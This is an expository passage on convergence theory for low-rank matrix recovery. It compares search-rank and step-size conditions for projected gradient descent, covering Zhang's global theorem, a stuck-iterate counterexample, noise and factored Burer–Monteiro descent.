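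Olikier and colleagues tested these methods on 100 random problems built to contain an apocalypse, with 600 × 400 matrices and search rank 15. The plain tangent-first method followed the apocalypse on 20 of them. In exact arithmetic it should do so on all 100, so rounding errors presumably prevented it on the other 80. On the 20 failed runs, the loss never fell below 16, even though the measure of stationarity fell below $10^{-13}$, lower than on any of the slow but successful runs of the safeguarded methods. Projected gradient descent and both new methods converged to the global minimiser on all 100 problems.

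The hybrid and the rank-reducing method were both much faster than projected gradient descent. In one detailed example, projected gradient descent took about 26.7 seconds to reach the target accuracy, compared with about 8.1 for the hybrid and 7.5 for the rank-reducing method. All three needed roughly 11,100 iterations, so the difference came from the time per iteration. With $\Delta=0.01$, the hybrid took only two full projected gradient steps in the whole run.

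These problems, including the starting point, were designed to make the tangent-first method fail. On a matrix completion problem from the same study, the plain tangent-first method and its two safeguarded versions were among the fastest. The experiments therefore favour adding a safeguard, which takes little computation, over computing a large decomposition at every step.

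## When projected gradient descent finds the right matrix

Projected gradient descent can converge to $X^*$ or to another stationary matrix, depending on how much the curvature of the loss varies across low-rank directions. The theorems differ mainly in how much variation they allow and in how far a search rank above $r^*$ compensates for it.

### Good measurements: the loss shrinks at every step

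Meka and colleagues proved that singular value projection recovers $X^*$ from noiseless data if $\delta_{2r}<1/3$ and the step size is $1/(1+\delta_{2r})$. They set the search rank equal to the true rank, but the argument works for any $r\ge r^*$. It takes only a few lines. Write $\delta$ for $\delta_{2r}$. Because the loss is quadratic,

$$f(Y)=f(X)+\langle\nabla f(X),Y-X\rangle+\tfrac12\lVert\mathcal A(Y-X)\rVert^2$$

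for every $Y$. Take $Y=X^+$, the next iterate. The difference $X^+-X$ has rank at most $2r$, so restricted isometry gives

$$f(X^+)\le f(X)+\langle\nabla f(X),X^+-X\rangle+\frac{1+\delta}{2}\lVert X^+-X\rVert_F^2.$$

At step size $1/(1+\delta)$, $X^+$ minimises the right-hand side over all matrices of rank at most $r$. Replacing $X^+$ by $X^*$ on that side can therefore only increase it. Now expand $f(X^*)=0$ with the first formula and subtract. The gradient terms cancel, which leaves

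$$f(X^+)\le\frac{1+\delta}{2}\lVert X-X^*\rVert_F^2-\frac12\lVert\mathcal A(X-X^*)\rVert^2.$$

The last term is $f(X)$, and restricted isometry bounds the first by $\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}f(X)$. Hence

$$f(X^+)\le\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}\,f(X).$$

At $\delta=0.2$ the factor is $0.4/0.8=1/2$, so every step at least halves the loss. Twenty steps reduce the loss by a factor of at least a million, and the Frobenius error by a factor of roughly a thousand. The factor is 0.22 at $\delta=0.1$ and 0.86 at $\delta=0.3$. At $\delta=1/3$ it reaches 1, and the argument no longer guarantees that the loss decreases.

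With $L=1+\delta$ and $\mu=1-\delta$, the factor is $L/\mu-1$, and the threshold $1/3$ corresponds to $L/\mu=2$. This was a mild condition by the standards of 2009. Goldfarb and Ma's analysis required $\delta_{3r}<1/\sqrt{30}$, about 0.18, and Lee and Bresler's greedy method required $\delta_{4r}\le0.04$.

### A larger search rank for worse measurements

A fixed limit on $L/\mu$ is often unrealistic in statistics. For example, if two explanatory variables in a sparse regression have a correlation of 0.9, the curvature is 1.9 along one direction and 0.1 along another, so the ratio is 19, and collecting more samples doesn't reduce it. Examples like this led Jain, Tewari and Kar (2014) to look for a guarantee that holds at any $L/\mu$. Their solution, in *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation*, was to project onto a larger set than is needed to contain the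 answer.

In the low-rank case, with $r\ge32(L/\mu)^2r^*$ and step size $2/(3L)$, the method brings the loss within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value that any matrix of rank $r^*$ attains. The number of steps is proportional to $(L/\mu)\log(f(X_0)/\varepsilon)$, where $X_0$ is the starting matrix. Here $L$ and $\mu$ refer to directions of rank up to $2r+r^*$.

The extra rank helps because truncating to rank $r$ does much less damage than any approximation of rank $r^*$. If $W$ has rank $q>r$, then for every matrix $Y$ of rank at most $r^*$,

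$$\lVert P_r(W)-W\rVert_F^2\le\frac{q-r}{q-r^*}\,\lVert Y-W\rVert_F^2.$$

Truncating $W$ to rank $r$ discards its $q-r$ smallest singular values, and the squared error is the sum of their squares. Any approximation of rank $r^*$ has a squared error of at least the sum of squares of the $q-r^*$ smallest, whose average square is no lower. The squared distance from $W$ to its truncation is therefore at most $(q-r)/(q-r^*)$ times the squared distance from $W$ to any matrix of rank $r^*$. For example, if $W$ has twenty singular values, all equal to 1, truncation to rank 10 gives a squared distance of 10, while every rank-one matrix is at a squared distance of at least 19. The definition of a nearest point alone would give a factor of 1. The smaller factor makes up for some of what the convergence proof loses because of nonconvexity.

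The constant 32 makes the result hard to use for choosing a search rank. For $L/\mu=4$ and $r^*=4$, it requires a search rank of 2,048, which does not restrict a 100 × 100 matrix because its rank is at most 100.

Liu and Barber (2018), in *Between hard and soft thresholding*, found the exact condition for this type of guarantee at step size $1/L$. They measure how far a projection departs from convex behaviour by its relative concavity, the largest possible value of

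$$\frac{\langle Y-P_r(Z),\,Z-P_r(Z)\rangle}{\lVert Y-P_r(Z)\rVert_F^2}$$

over all $Z$ and all $Y$ of rank at most $r^*$. Projection onto a convex set containing $Y$ would make this zero or negative, because the nearest point separates $Z$ from the set. For truncation the largest value is $\tfrac12\sqrt{r^*/r}$. The worst case is easy to construct. Let $Z$ be the identity, so that truncation keeps $r$ ones, and let $Y$ have $r^*$ entries equal to $\sqrt{r/r^*}$ on discarded diagonal positions. The numerator is $\sqrt{rr^*}$ and the denominator $2r$.

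Their convergence proof needs a relative concavity below $\mu/(2L)$, which for truncation means

$$r>\left(\frac{L}{\mu}\right)^2r^*.$$

If the inequality is reversed, there is a loss with curvature between $\mu$ and $L$ for which the method never moves from some starting matrix, even though a matrix of rank $r^*$ has a lower loss. For $L/\mu=4$ and $r^*=4$, the condition is $r>64$, a large improvement on 2,048.

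Truncation is not the best choice under this criterion. Liu and Barber prove that no rule for reducing a matrix to rank $r$ can have relative concavity below $\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho=r^*/r$, and that a rule they call reciprocal thresholding attains this value. It keeps the $r$ largest singular values but replaces each such $\sigma$ by

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(\sigma+\sqrt{\sigma^2-(1-\rho^2)\tau^2}\Bigr),$$

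where $\tau$ is the largest discarded singular value. A singular value just above the cut shrinks by almost half if $\rho$ is small, while one ten times larger shrinks by about a quarter of one per cent. The condition improves to $r>(2L/\mu-1)r^*$, or $r>28$ in the example. Shrinking all singular values by the same amount until only $r$ remain gives no guarantee of this kind at any search rank. These are worst-case comparisons, though. On generic problems Liu and Barber found that truncation and its rivals often performed nearly identically, and the differences became substantial only on problems that imitate the worst case.

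### What a zero gradient at the answer adds

At $r=r^*$, Liu and Barber's condition becomes $L/\mu<1$, which is impossible, but the argument of Meka and colleagues works whenever $L/\mu<2$. The conditions differ because the guarantees have different assumptions. Liu and Barber compare the outcome with an arbitrary matrix of rank $r^*$ and allow losses whose unconstrained minimiser has high rank. Meka and colleagues' argument applies to noiseless matrix sensing, where the gradient vanishes at $X^*$, so moving away from $X^*$ in a low-rank direction always raises the loss.

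Zhang shows how much this fact adds to the relative-concavity inequality. Let $E=X-X^*$ and $E^+=X^+-X^*$. For $\eta\le1/L$, the inequality and the curvature bounds give

$$2\eta\bigl(f(X^+)-f(X^*)\bigr)\le(1-\eta\mu)\lVert E\rVert_F^2-\bigl(1-\sqrt{r^*/r}\bigr)\lVert E^+\rVert_F^2.$$

With a zero gradient at $X^*$, the left-hand side is at least $\eta\mu\lVert E^+\rVert_F^2$. Rearranging,

$$\lVert E^+\rVert_F^2\le\frac{1-\eta\mu}{1-\sqrt{r^*/r}+\eta\mu}\,\lVert E\rVert_F^2.$$

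The factor is below 1 if $\eta>\sqrt{r^*/r}/(2\mu)$, and such a step size exists when $r>\tfrac14(L/\mu)^2r^*$. This is a quarter of the search rank that Liu and Barber need. At $r=r^*$ and $\eta=1/L$, the factor is $L/\mu-1$, the same as in the 2009 argument, but it applies to the squared distance instead of the loss.

### Zhang's global theorem

The 2026 revision of the paper by Teng Zhang (not the Zhang of McRae and Zhang) goes further. The theorem has four premises.

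1. **Curvature up to rank $r+r^*$.** At every matrix $X$, the second derivative of $f$ along any direction $E$ of rank at most $r+r^*$ lies between $\mu\lVert E\rVert_F^2$ and $L\lVert E\rVert_F^2$, with $\mu>0$. For matrix sensing this is restricted isometry at the rank of the error $X-X^*$, up to a rescaling of the measurements.
2. **An upper bound up to rank $2r$.** The bound by $L$ also holds for directions of rank at most $2r$, because two successive iterates can differ by a matrix of that rank. The lower bound need not hold there, so a rank-$2r$ matrix may give only zero measurements.
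3. **A low-rank minimiser.** $X^*$ has rank $r^*\le r$ and minimises $f$ over all matrices, not just those of low rank. Its gradient is therefore zero.
4. **Enough search rank.** The curvature ratio satisfies $L/\mu<1+2\sqrt{r/r^*}$.

Under these premises, projected gradient descent converges linearly to $X^*$ from every starting matrix of rank at most $r$, however the projection resolves ties, provided that

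$$\sqrt{\frac{r^*}{r}}\,\frac{L-\mu}{2L\mu}<\eta<\frac1L.$$

The fourth premise is equivalent to this interval being non-empty, which requires a search rank $r>\tfrac14(L/\mu-1)^2r^*$. When $r=r^*$, $L/\mu$ must be below 3, or equivalently the isometry constant must be below $1/2$. Quadrupling the search rank raises these limits to 5 and $2/3$. The same threshold determines when factored problems have no spurious local minima.

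When $L=4$, $\mu=1$ and $r^*=4$, the search rank must exceed $\tfrac14\cdot9\cdot4=9$, so it must be at least 10. At $r=10$, the step size must lie between about 0.237 and 0.25, which is a narrow range. The lower limit falls to $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac38=0.1875$ at $r=16$ and to 0.125 at $r=36$, while the upper limit stays at 0.25.

| Result | Condition on the search rank | Smallest $r$ for $L/\mu=4$, $r^*=4$ | Uses zero gradient at $X^*$ |
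|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | $r\ge32(L/\mu)^2r^*$ | 2,048 | no |
| Liu and Barber, truncation | $r>(L/\mu)^2r^*$ | 65 | no |
| Liu and Barber, reciprocal thresholding | $r>(2L/\mu-1)r^*$ | 29 | no |
| Liu and Barber's inequality with a zero gradient | $r>\tfrac14(L/\mu)^2r^*$ | 17 | yes |
| Zhang | $r>\tfrac14(L/\mu-1)^2r^*$ | 10 | yes |

The table holds $L/\mu$ fixed, but in practice the ratio can grow with $r$ because the bounds must cover more directions. This can cancel the benefit for Gaussian measurements, where the number required grows like $k/\delta^2$. Going from $r=r^*$ to $r=4r^*$ relaxes the required $\delta$ from $1/2$ to $2/3$ but raises $k=r+r^*$ from $2r^*$ to $5r^*$, so the required number of measurements rises by about 40 per cent. A larger search rank therefore does little to make up for too few measurements. It helps most when $L/\mu$ is large for some structural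 reason, such as correlated measurements, and stays roughly constant as $r$ grows.

### Why no wrong matrix is a fixed point

The proof starts by comparing the gradient with the error $E=X-X^*$. Restricted curvature bounds cannot control the whole gradient, which may have full rank. Zhang therefore keeps only the part whose columns lie in the combined column space of $X$ and $X^*$, and whose rows lie in their combined row space. All matrices of this form have rank at most $r+r^*$, and together they make up a linear space $\mathcal S$. On $\mathcal S$ the second derivative lies between $\mu$ and $L$ in every direction. Integrating it along the line from $X^*$, where the gradient is zero, to $X$ gives the compressed gradient estimate

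$$\Bigl\lVert \nabla f(X)_{\mathcal S}-\frac{L+\mu}{2}E\Bigr\rVert_F\le\frac{L-\mu}{2}\lVert E\rVert_F.$$

After division by $(L+\mu)/2$, the compressed gradient differs from $E$ by at most $\delta$ times the length of $E$, where $\delta=(L-\mu)/(L+\mu)$. For $L=4$ and $\mu=1$, $\delta$ is 0.6.

Suppose now that $X\ne X^*$ has rank $r$ and that the tangent part of its gradient is zero, as the fixed-point test requires. Let $Z$ be the compressed gradient divided by $-(L+\mu)/2$. It lies in the normal space at $X$ and satisfies

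$$\lVert X+Z-X^*\rVert_F\le\delta\lVert X-X^*\rVert_F.$$

So adding $Z$ to $X$ brings it substantially closer to $X^*$, even though $Z$ shares no row or column directions with $X$. The matrix inequality at the centre of the proof states that $Z$ must then have a large singular value:

$$\lVert Z\rVert\ge\sqrt{\frac{r}{r^*}}\;\frac{1-\delta^2}{\delta}\;\sigma_r(X).$$

To see where the factor $\sqrt{r/r^*}$ comes from, write $a=1-\delta^2$ and complete the square in the previous condition. The result is

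$$\Bigl\lVert X+\frac Za-X^*\Bigr\rVert_F^2\le\frac{\delta^2}{a^2}\lVert Z\rVert_F^2.$$

Since $X$ and $Z$ occupy perpendicular blocks, the singular values of $X+Z/a$ are those of $X$ together with those of $Z/a$. The matrix $X^*$ has rank $r^*$ and can match at most $r^*$ of them. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the left-hand side is at least the sum of the squares of the others. Suppose $j$ of the $r^*$ largest belong to $Z/a$. Then at least $r-r^*+j$ singular values of $X$ are among the unmatched ones, and each is at least $\sigma_r(X)$. The unmatched singular values of $Z$ appear on both sides, but with a smaller coefficient on the right, so dropping them is safe. This leaves

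$$a^2(r-r^*+j)\,\sigma_r(X)^2\le\delta^2 j\,\lVert Z\rVert^2.$$

If $j$ were zero, $Z$ would be zero and $X$ would equal $X^*$. Otherwise $(r-r^*+j)/j$ is smallest at $j=r^*$, where it equals $r/r^*$, and taking square roots gives the inequality. A wrong matrix of rank $r$ thus has $r$ nonzero singular values, while the correction towards $X^*$ can be concentrated in at most $r^*$ directions. The more the search rank exceeds $r^*$, the larger the correction must be in those directions.

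In terms of the original gradient, the bound is

$$\lVert\nabla f(X)_N\rVert\ge\sqrt{\frac r{r^*}}\;\frac{2L\mu}{L-\mu}\;\sigma_r(X).$$

A fixed point must satisfy $\eta\lVert\nabla f(X)_N\rVert\le\sigma_r(X)$. The two conditions cannot both hold when $\eta$ exceeds the lower end of Zhang's interval. A matrix of rank below $r$ is a fixed point only if its whole gradient is zero. For $X\ne X^*$, the lower curvature bound gives $\langle\nabla f(X),E\rangle\ge\mu\lVert E\rVert_F^2>0$, so the gradient cannot be zero. Therefore $X^*$ is the only fixed point. Ha and colleagues had reached the same conclusion under the stricter conditions $L/\mu<2$ and $1/(2\mu)<\eta\le1/L$.

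### From a unique fixed point to a rate

A unique fixed point does not guarantee convergence, since the steps could become tiny while the error is still large. Zhang excludes this by finding a constant $b>0$ such that

$$\lVert X^+-X\rVert_F\ge b\,\lVert X-X^*\rVert_F$$

at every $X$ of rank at most $r$. The proof splits according to the size of the tangent part of the gradient.

If the tangent part of the gradient is large, the projection cannot cancel it. The projection discards only a component perpendicular to the row and column spaces of $X^+$, and this component overlaps with the tangent space at $X$ only to the extent that those spaces have rotated during the step. This gives $\lVert X^+-X\rVert_F\ge\eta\lVert\nabla f(X)_T\rVert_F/\sqrt{10}$.

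If the tangent part is small, $X$ nearly satisfies the hypotheses of the matrix inequality. The same reasoning then works with $\delta$ replaced by a slightly larger number $\hat\delta=\delta+\varepsilon$, and $\eta\lVert\nabla f(X)\rVert$ exceeds $\sigma_r(X)$ by an amount proportional to the error. Some of the new singular values are therefore too large for the projection to discard them all without a substantial change to $X$. In numbers,

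$$\lVert X^+-X\rVert_F\ge\tfrac12\bigl(\eta\lVert\nabla f(X)\rVert-\sigma_r(X)\bigr).$$

With $\eta_0=\eta(L+\mu)/2$, the two cases together give

$$b=\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon\eta_0}{\sqrt{10}},\ \frac{1-\hat\delta}{2\sqrt{r^*}}\left(\eta_0-\sqrt{\frac{r^*}{r}}\,\frac{\hat\delta}{1-\hat\delta^2}\right)\right\},$$

which is positive for small enough $\varepsilon$ whenever $\eta$ is in the interval.

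The last ingredient is the decrease in the loss. For $\eta<1/L$, each step lowers $f$ by at least $\tfrac12(1/\eta-L)\lVert X^+-X\rVert_F^2$, as the previous section derived. Substituting the minimum progress, and using $f(X)-f(X^*)\le\tfrac L2\lVert X-X^*\rVert_F^2$, yields

$$f(X^+)-f(X^*)\le\left[1-\left(\frac1{\eta L}-1\right)b^2\right]\bigl(f(X)-f(X^*)\bigr).$$

This is linear convergence, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. For $L=4$, $\mu=1$, $r^*=4$, $r=16$ and $\eta=0.22$, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives $b\approx0.004$. The bound then guarantees that the loss falls by only about two parts in a million per step, which allows some 330,000 steps to halve it. The formula never guarantees a reduction of more than 2.5 per cent per step.

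Zhang acknowledges that the factor need not improve on earlier estimates where both apply. For instance, at $r=64$ and $\eta=0.25$, the simpler argument based on relative concavity guarantees that the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per step. The new theorem matters because it covers search ranks from 10 to 16 in this example, where the simpler argument gives no guarantee, but it does not realistically predict running time.

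### A loss on which small steps get stuck

The lower limit on the step size is unusual, since in most gradient methods a smaller step is slower but safer. Zhang shows with a quadratic loss that the limit is real. Split the rows and columns into a block of size $r^*$, a block of size $r$ and any remainder. Let $X^*$ be the identity on the first block and zero elsewhere. With $\mu=1$, the loss is

$$f(X)=\tfrac12\lVert X-X^*\rVert_F^2+\frac{L-1}{4}\left[\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}(X_{11}-I)}{\sqrt{r^*}}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}X_{22}}{\sqrt r}\right)^2+\lVert X_{12}+X_{21}^{\top}\rVert_F^2\right].$$

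The squared sum of traces creates the trap. If the first block is missing, its term is negative, and positive entries in the second block partly cancel it. The final term raises the curvature along off-diagonal directions, which would otherwise offer an easier route from the second block to the first.

We keep $L=4$, $r^*=4$ and $r=16$. The curvatures of this loss are 1 and 4 in all directions, $X^*$ is its minimiser, and the search rank is above 9, so all four premises hold. The wrong matrix $\bar X$ has 0.3 times the identity in the second block and zeros elsewhere. At $\bar X$, the first trace term is $-2$ and the second is $1.2$, so their sum is $-0.8$. The gradient is $-1.6$ times the identity in the first block and zero in the second, where the gradients of the two loss terms cancel.

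One gradient step adds four singular values equal to $1.6\eta$ to the existing sixteen, which equal 0.3. Projection keeps the sixteen largest. At $\eta=0.15$, the new values are 0.24, so projection removes all four and every step returns $\bar X$. At $\eta=0.2$, they are 0.32 and displace four of the old ones. The new values exceed the old ones when $\eta>0.3/1.6=0.1875$, which is the lower limit in the theorem.

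The coupled 2 × 2 example from the previous section also attains the limit. It has $\mu=0.6$, $L=1.4$ and $r=r^*=1$, so the theorem's step-size interval runs from about 0.476 to 0.714. Projected gradient descent succeeds with $\eta=0.5$, which is inside this interval, but gets stuck with $\eta=0.2$, which is below it.

The search rank determines how serious the trap is. In Zhang's example at $r=16$, $\bar X$ is a strict saddle, so it is a problem only for starts at $\bar X$ or on a path into it. For search ranks from 4 to 8, the corresponding matrix is a strict local minimum and a fixed point for every step size below $1/L$. At $r=9$ it is a degenerate critical point, but still a fixed point for all those step sizes. The premise on the search rank therefore cannot be relaxed if the guarantee must cover every start and keep $\eta<1/L$.

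No such example supports the upper limit $1/L$, which comes from requiring the loss to decrease at every step. In the first worked example of the previous section, where $L=\mu=1$, the theorem allows step sizes from 0 to 1, but every positive step size below 2 succeeds.

### Why the target's condition number drops out

The step-size interval and the global rate do not depend on the target condition number $\kappa$, because the method takes its gradient step in the entries of the full matrix, where the curvature depends only on the measurements. With perfect measurements, a single step of size 1 reaches $X^*$ whatever its singular values are. The proof does use the iterate's singular value $\sigma_r(X)$, which may be small, but the matrix inequality compares the normal gradient with $\sigma_r(X)$, so it cancels from the condition on $\eta$.

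Gradient descent on the factors behaves differently because the gradient with respect to $U$ is $\nabla f(X)V$, so $U$ changes little in directions where $V$ is small.

The comparison is in number of iterations and leaves out the time each one takes. Iterative routines for the projection can slow down when the singular values on either side of the cut are close. The rate still depends on $r^*$ through the factor $1/\sqrt{r^*}$ in $b$.

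### Starting close to the answer

Zhang's local theorem removes both the premise on the search rank and the lower limit on the step size. It applies if the initial loss satisfies

$$f(X_0)-f(X^*)\le0.01\,\frac{\mu^2}{L}\,\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)^2.$$

For any $\eta$ between 0 and $1/L$, each step then multiplies the excess loss by at most

$$1-\frac{\mu}{75L}\,\eta L(1-\eta L).$$

The bound is best at $\eta=1/(2L)$. With $L/\mu=4$, each step then multiplies the excess loss by at most $1-1/1200$, so halving it takes about 830 steps in the worst case. This is slow, but hundreds of times faster than the global bound in the earlier example.

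Close to $X^*$ there is no need for a new singular value to displace an old one. The error itself is almost tangent to the low-rank matrices at $X$, because its normal part satisfies

$$\lVert E_N\rVert_F\le\frac{\lVert E\rVert_F^2}{\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)}.$$

Halving the error thus reduces the bound on its normal part to a quarter. Within the region that the theorem allows, the tangent part of the gradient is large enough for the method to make progress at any step size below $1/L$. Small steps can therefore get stuck only at matrices some distance from the answer.

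The size of that region also depends on the smallest nonzero singular value of $X^*$. With $L=4$, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma_{r^*}(X^*)=1$, the initial excess loss can be at most 0.0025. If the smallest nonzero singular value is 0.1 instead, the limit is 0.000025. A poorly conditioned target therefore requires a more accurate starting point, although it does not worsen the local convergence rate.

When $r=r^*$, linear convergence near $X^*$ agrees with the standard theory of gradient descent on a smooth surface. The theorem also covers the over-parameterised case $r>r^*$, where the search allows a higher rank than $X^*$ has and the standard results do not apply. This case is more informative because plain factored gradient descent can slow to a sublinear rate.

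### Noise, inexact projections and unobserved entries

With noisy data, there is usually no low-rank minimiser. If there are fewer measurements than entries, some higher-rank matrix typically fits the noise exactly, and no low-rank matrix fits as well. The gradient at the true matrix is then a sum of the $A_i$ weighted, up to sign, by the noise values, and Zhang's theorem no longer applies.

Several older guarantees still hold in a weaker form. Meka and colleagues show that the residual of singular value projection shrinks at a linear rate until its norm is about $C$ times that of the noise, for any $C$ above $(1+\delta)/(1-3\delta)$. This limit is 3 at $\delta=0.2$ and 13 at $\delta=0.3$. The result of Jain and colleagues does not assume a zero gradient, so the method still fits the data at least as well as the best matrix of rank $r^*$, up to $\varepsilon$. But a larger search set can also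 fit more of the noise. In Jain and colleagues' bound for sparse vectors, the error from noise grows with the square root of the total number of nonzero entries allowed in the search and the true vector combined.

Another option is to change the loss so that its minimiser has low rank again. McRae (2024), in *Low solution rank of the matrix LASSO under RIP*, adds the nuclear-norm penalty $\lambda\lVert X\rVert_*$ to the least-squares loss. After each gradient step, the algorithm subtracts $\eta\lambda$ from every singular value, stopping at zero, and keeps the $r$ largest. Let $\hat X$ minimise the penalised loss over all matrices. Suppose that $\delta_{2r}<1/3$, the step size $\eta$ is $1/(1+\delta_{2r})$, and $r$ is at least the rank of $\hat X$. Then, from any start of rank at most $r$, each step multiplies the squared distance to $\hat X$ by at most $2\delta_{2r}/(1-\delta_{2r})$.

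The proof bounds the excess penalised loss after a step above by $\delta_{2r}\lVert X-\hat X\rVert_F^2$ and below by $\tfrac12(1-\delta_{2r})\lVert X^+-\hat X\rVert_F^2$. Combining the two bounds gives the factor $2\delta_{2r}/(1-\delta_{2r})$, the same as in the noiseless case.

For this to be useful, $\hat X$ must have low rank. McRae proves that its rank is at most $1.1\,r^*$ if

$$\delta_{2r^*}+\frac{\lVert\sum_i\xi_iA_i\rVert}{\lambda}\le\frac1{16},$$

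where the $\xi_i$ are the noise values. For a true rank of 10, a search rank of 11 is then enough. The condition is demanding, since the penalty weight must be at least sixteen times the spectral norm of the noise term, and the algorithm converges to $\hat X$, an estimate of $X^*$ whose accuracy depends on the noise.

Zhang's theorem also assumes that every projection is exact. In large problems, the singular vectors are often computed only approximately, which changes the update and could invalidate the comparison between old and new singular values on which the proof depends. An analysis would have to account for that error in both the minimum progress and the decrease in the loss. The theorem does not cover matrix completion either, because any unobserved entry rules out a positive $\mu$.

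## Factoring the matrix instead of projecting it

The projection is the slow part of projected gradient descent, and factored gradient descent does without it. The method writes the matrix as a product $X=UV^{\top}$, where $U$ has $n_1$ rows, $V$ has $n_2$ rows and each has $r$ columns. It then minimises

$$g(U,V)=f(UV^{\top})$$

over the two factors. Every such product has rank at most $r$, and every matrix of rank at most $r$ is such a product, so the rank limit holds automatically. A symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues needs only one factor, $X=UU^{\top}$. Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro used this device in 2003 to solve semidefinite programs, which are optimisation problems over such symmetric matrices, and the literature calls it the Burer–Monteiro factorisation.

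### The update and its price

By the chain rule, one step of gradient descent on the factors is

$$U^{+}=U-\eta\,\nabla f(X)\,V,\qquad V^{+}=V-\eta\,\nabla f(X)^{\top}U.$$

With a single factor and a symmetric gradient, it is $U^{+}=U-2\eta\,\nabla f(X)\,U$.

The factors contain $r(n_1+n_2)$ numbers, which for a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix at search rank 10 is 200,000 instead of 100 million, and a step needs only matrix products. How much time this saves depends on the measurements. In matrix completion, a step computes residuals only at the observed entries, each from one row of $U$ and one row of $V$. With dense Gaussian measurements, each measurement matrix has $n_1n_2$ entries, so the factored and projected methods both spend much of their time reading these matrices.

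Factoring makes the loss harder to minimise. Hou, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence for Low-rank Matrix Recovery via Riemannian Gradient Descent*, point out that least squares is quadratic in $X$ but of fourth degree in $U$, and that each critical point becomes a family because $U$ and $UR$ give the same matrix for every rotation $R$. The loss cannot be convex, because $U$ and $-U$ fit the data equally well but their average is zero.

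Factored descent also ignores part of the gradient. If $X$ has rank $r$, the normal part of $\nabla f(X)$ gives zero when multiplied by $V$, so only the tangent part moves the factors. In the earlier example with $X^*=\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and starting point $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.4)$, if both factors start at $(0,\sqrt{0.4})$, the first coordinate stays at zero and the iterates converge to the zero matrix, as they did for the tangent-first method. But if both factors start from the same vector $u$ with a tiny nonzero first coordinate, each step multiplies that coordinate by $1+\eta(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)$. The coordinate grows while $\lVert u\rVert<1$, so the iterates escape the zero matrix.

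### The scalar case

The function $g(u,v)=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, the earlier example of a strict saddle, shows the geometry in two dimensions. Its minimisers form the two branches of the hyperbola $uv=1$, one where both coordinates are positive and one where both are negative, and the saddle at the origin lies between them. The gradient is $(uv-1)(v,u)$, so gradient descent with small steps converges to the saddle only if it starts on the line $u=-v$.

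The curvature along a valley floor is zero, and the curvature across it is $u^2+v^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,0.1)$. Gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature, so the limit is 1 near $(1,1)$ and about 0.02 near $(10,0.1)$. Both points represent the same solution and differ only in how they divide the scale between $u$ and $v$.

### Why balance seemed necessary

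For matrices the ambiguity is larger. If $G$ is any invertible $r\times r$ matrix, $UG$ and $V(G^{-1})^{\top}$ have the same product as $U$ and $V$. This is why the factors of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 contain 400 numbers although the matrix has only 396 degrees of freedom. The difference is $r^2=4$, the number of entries in $G$.

Tu, Boczar and colleagues (2015), in *Low-rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Procrustes Flow*, put the factors on an equal footing by adding the penalty

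$$\tfrac1{16}\lVert U^{\top}U-V^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$$

to the loss $\tfrac12\lVert\mathcal A(UV^{\top})-y\rVert^2$. In the scalar case, the penalty is zero only at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ among all points of the hyperbola. For larger ranks it still allows rotations.

The penalty also helped with proofs. Stacking $U$ on top of $V$ gives a single tall factor $W$, and $UV^{\top}$ is an off-diagonal block of the symmetric matrix $WW^{\top}$. The measurements give no information about the diagonal blocks, but the penalty controls them, so theorems about symmetric problems carry over. However, McRae and Zhang recount that Zhang's own earlier analysis of this kind lost a factor of two in the admissible isometry constant in the conversion.

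They show that the penalty is unnecessary, because the same guarantees hold without it at the sharp threshold. They add that it takes extra computation, needs precise tuning for the theorems to apply, and seems to have so little practical effect that users often omit it. Imbalance cannot create bad local minima because replacing $(U,V)$ by $(UG,V(G^{-1})^{\top})$ is an invertible linear change of variables that leaves the loss unchanged, so it maps second-order critical points to second-order critical points.

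Imbalance can still slow the descent, as the point $(10,0.1)$ shows, but gradient descent creates little of it. In the scalar case, each step multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2(uv-1)^2$. For matrices, the first-order changes in $U^{\top}U$ and $V^{\top}V$ are identical, so they cancel in the difference $U^{\top}U-V^{\top}V$. Factors that start balanced therefore stay nearly balanced when the steps are small.

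### From factored critical points to fixed points

Ha and colleagues proved that if $(U,V)$ is a second-order critical point of the factored loss, then $X=UV^{\top}$ is a fixed point of projected gradient descent for every step size up to $1/L$, where $L$ bounds the curvature of $f$ along directions of rank up to $2r$.

The proof tests the curvature in one well-chosen direction. Suppose $X$ has rank $r$, and write $\nabla$ for $\nabla f(X)$. A zero factored gradient means $\nabla V=0$ and $\nabla^{\top}U=0$, so the tangent part of $\nabla$ is zero. This is the first half of the fixed-point test. The second half requires $\eta\lVert\nabla\rVert\le\sigma_r(X)$. Moving the factors in a direction $(A,B)$ gives the second derivative

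$$2\langle\nabla,AB^{\top}\rangle+\nabla^2f(X)\bigl[UB^{\top}+AV^{\top}\bigr],$$

where the last term is the second derivative of $f$ along the matrix in brackets. Let $p$ and $q$ be the leading singular vectors of $\nabla$, and let $u_r$ and $v_r$ be the singular vectors of $X$ for its smallest nonzero singular value. Choose

$$A=-p\,u_r^{\top}U,\qquad B=q\,v_r^{\top}V.$$

This turns the weakest direction of $X$ towards the direction in which the gradient is strongest. Since $UV^{\top}=X$, the first term equals $-2\sigma_r(X)\lVert\nabla\rVert$. The matrix in brackets becomes $\sigma_r(X)(u_rq^{\top}-pv_r^{\top})$, whose squared norm is $2\sigma_r(X)^2$, so the second term is at most $2L\sigma_r(X)^2$. The sum cannot be negative at a second-order critical point, so $\lVert\nabla\rVert\le L\sigma_r(X)$, which is the second half of the test at $\eta=1/L$. Both terms depend on the factors only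 through $X$, so the proof does not require $U$ and $V$ to be balanced.

If $X$ has rank below $r$, at least one factor has linearly dependent columns. Suppose $U$ does, so $Uw=0$ for some unit vector $w$. Take $A=-pw^{\top}$ and $B=c\,qw^{\top}$ with $c>0$. The first term is then $-2c\lVert\nabla\rVert$, and the second does not depend on $c$. For large $c$ the sum is negative unless $\nabla=0$, so the gradient must vanish completely.

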